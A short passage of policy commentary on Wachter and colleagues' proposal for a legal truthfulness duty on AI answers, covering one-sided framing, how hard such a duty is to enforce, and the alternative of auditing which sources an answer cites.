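This duty would cover one-sided selection and perhaps framing, which defamation law mostly doesn't cover because there is no single false sentence or injured company to point to. That would also make the duty hard to enforce. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the harms are hard to measure, and that removing every half-truth before release would require a complete and widely accepted body of knowledge to check against. A regulator who decided which findings about free buses an answer should put first could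 also introduce a slant.

Wachter and colleagues want open, democratic processes to help decide what counts as truthful. They also want companies to draw on more varied and representative sources. The second proposal would be easier to enforce, because auditors can check which sites an answer cites without ruling on what is true.
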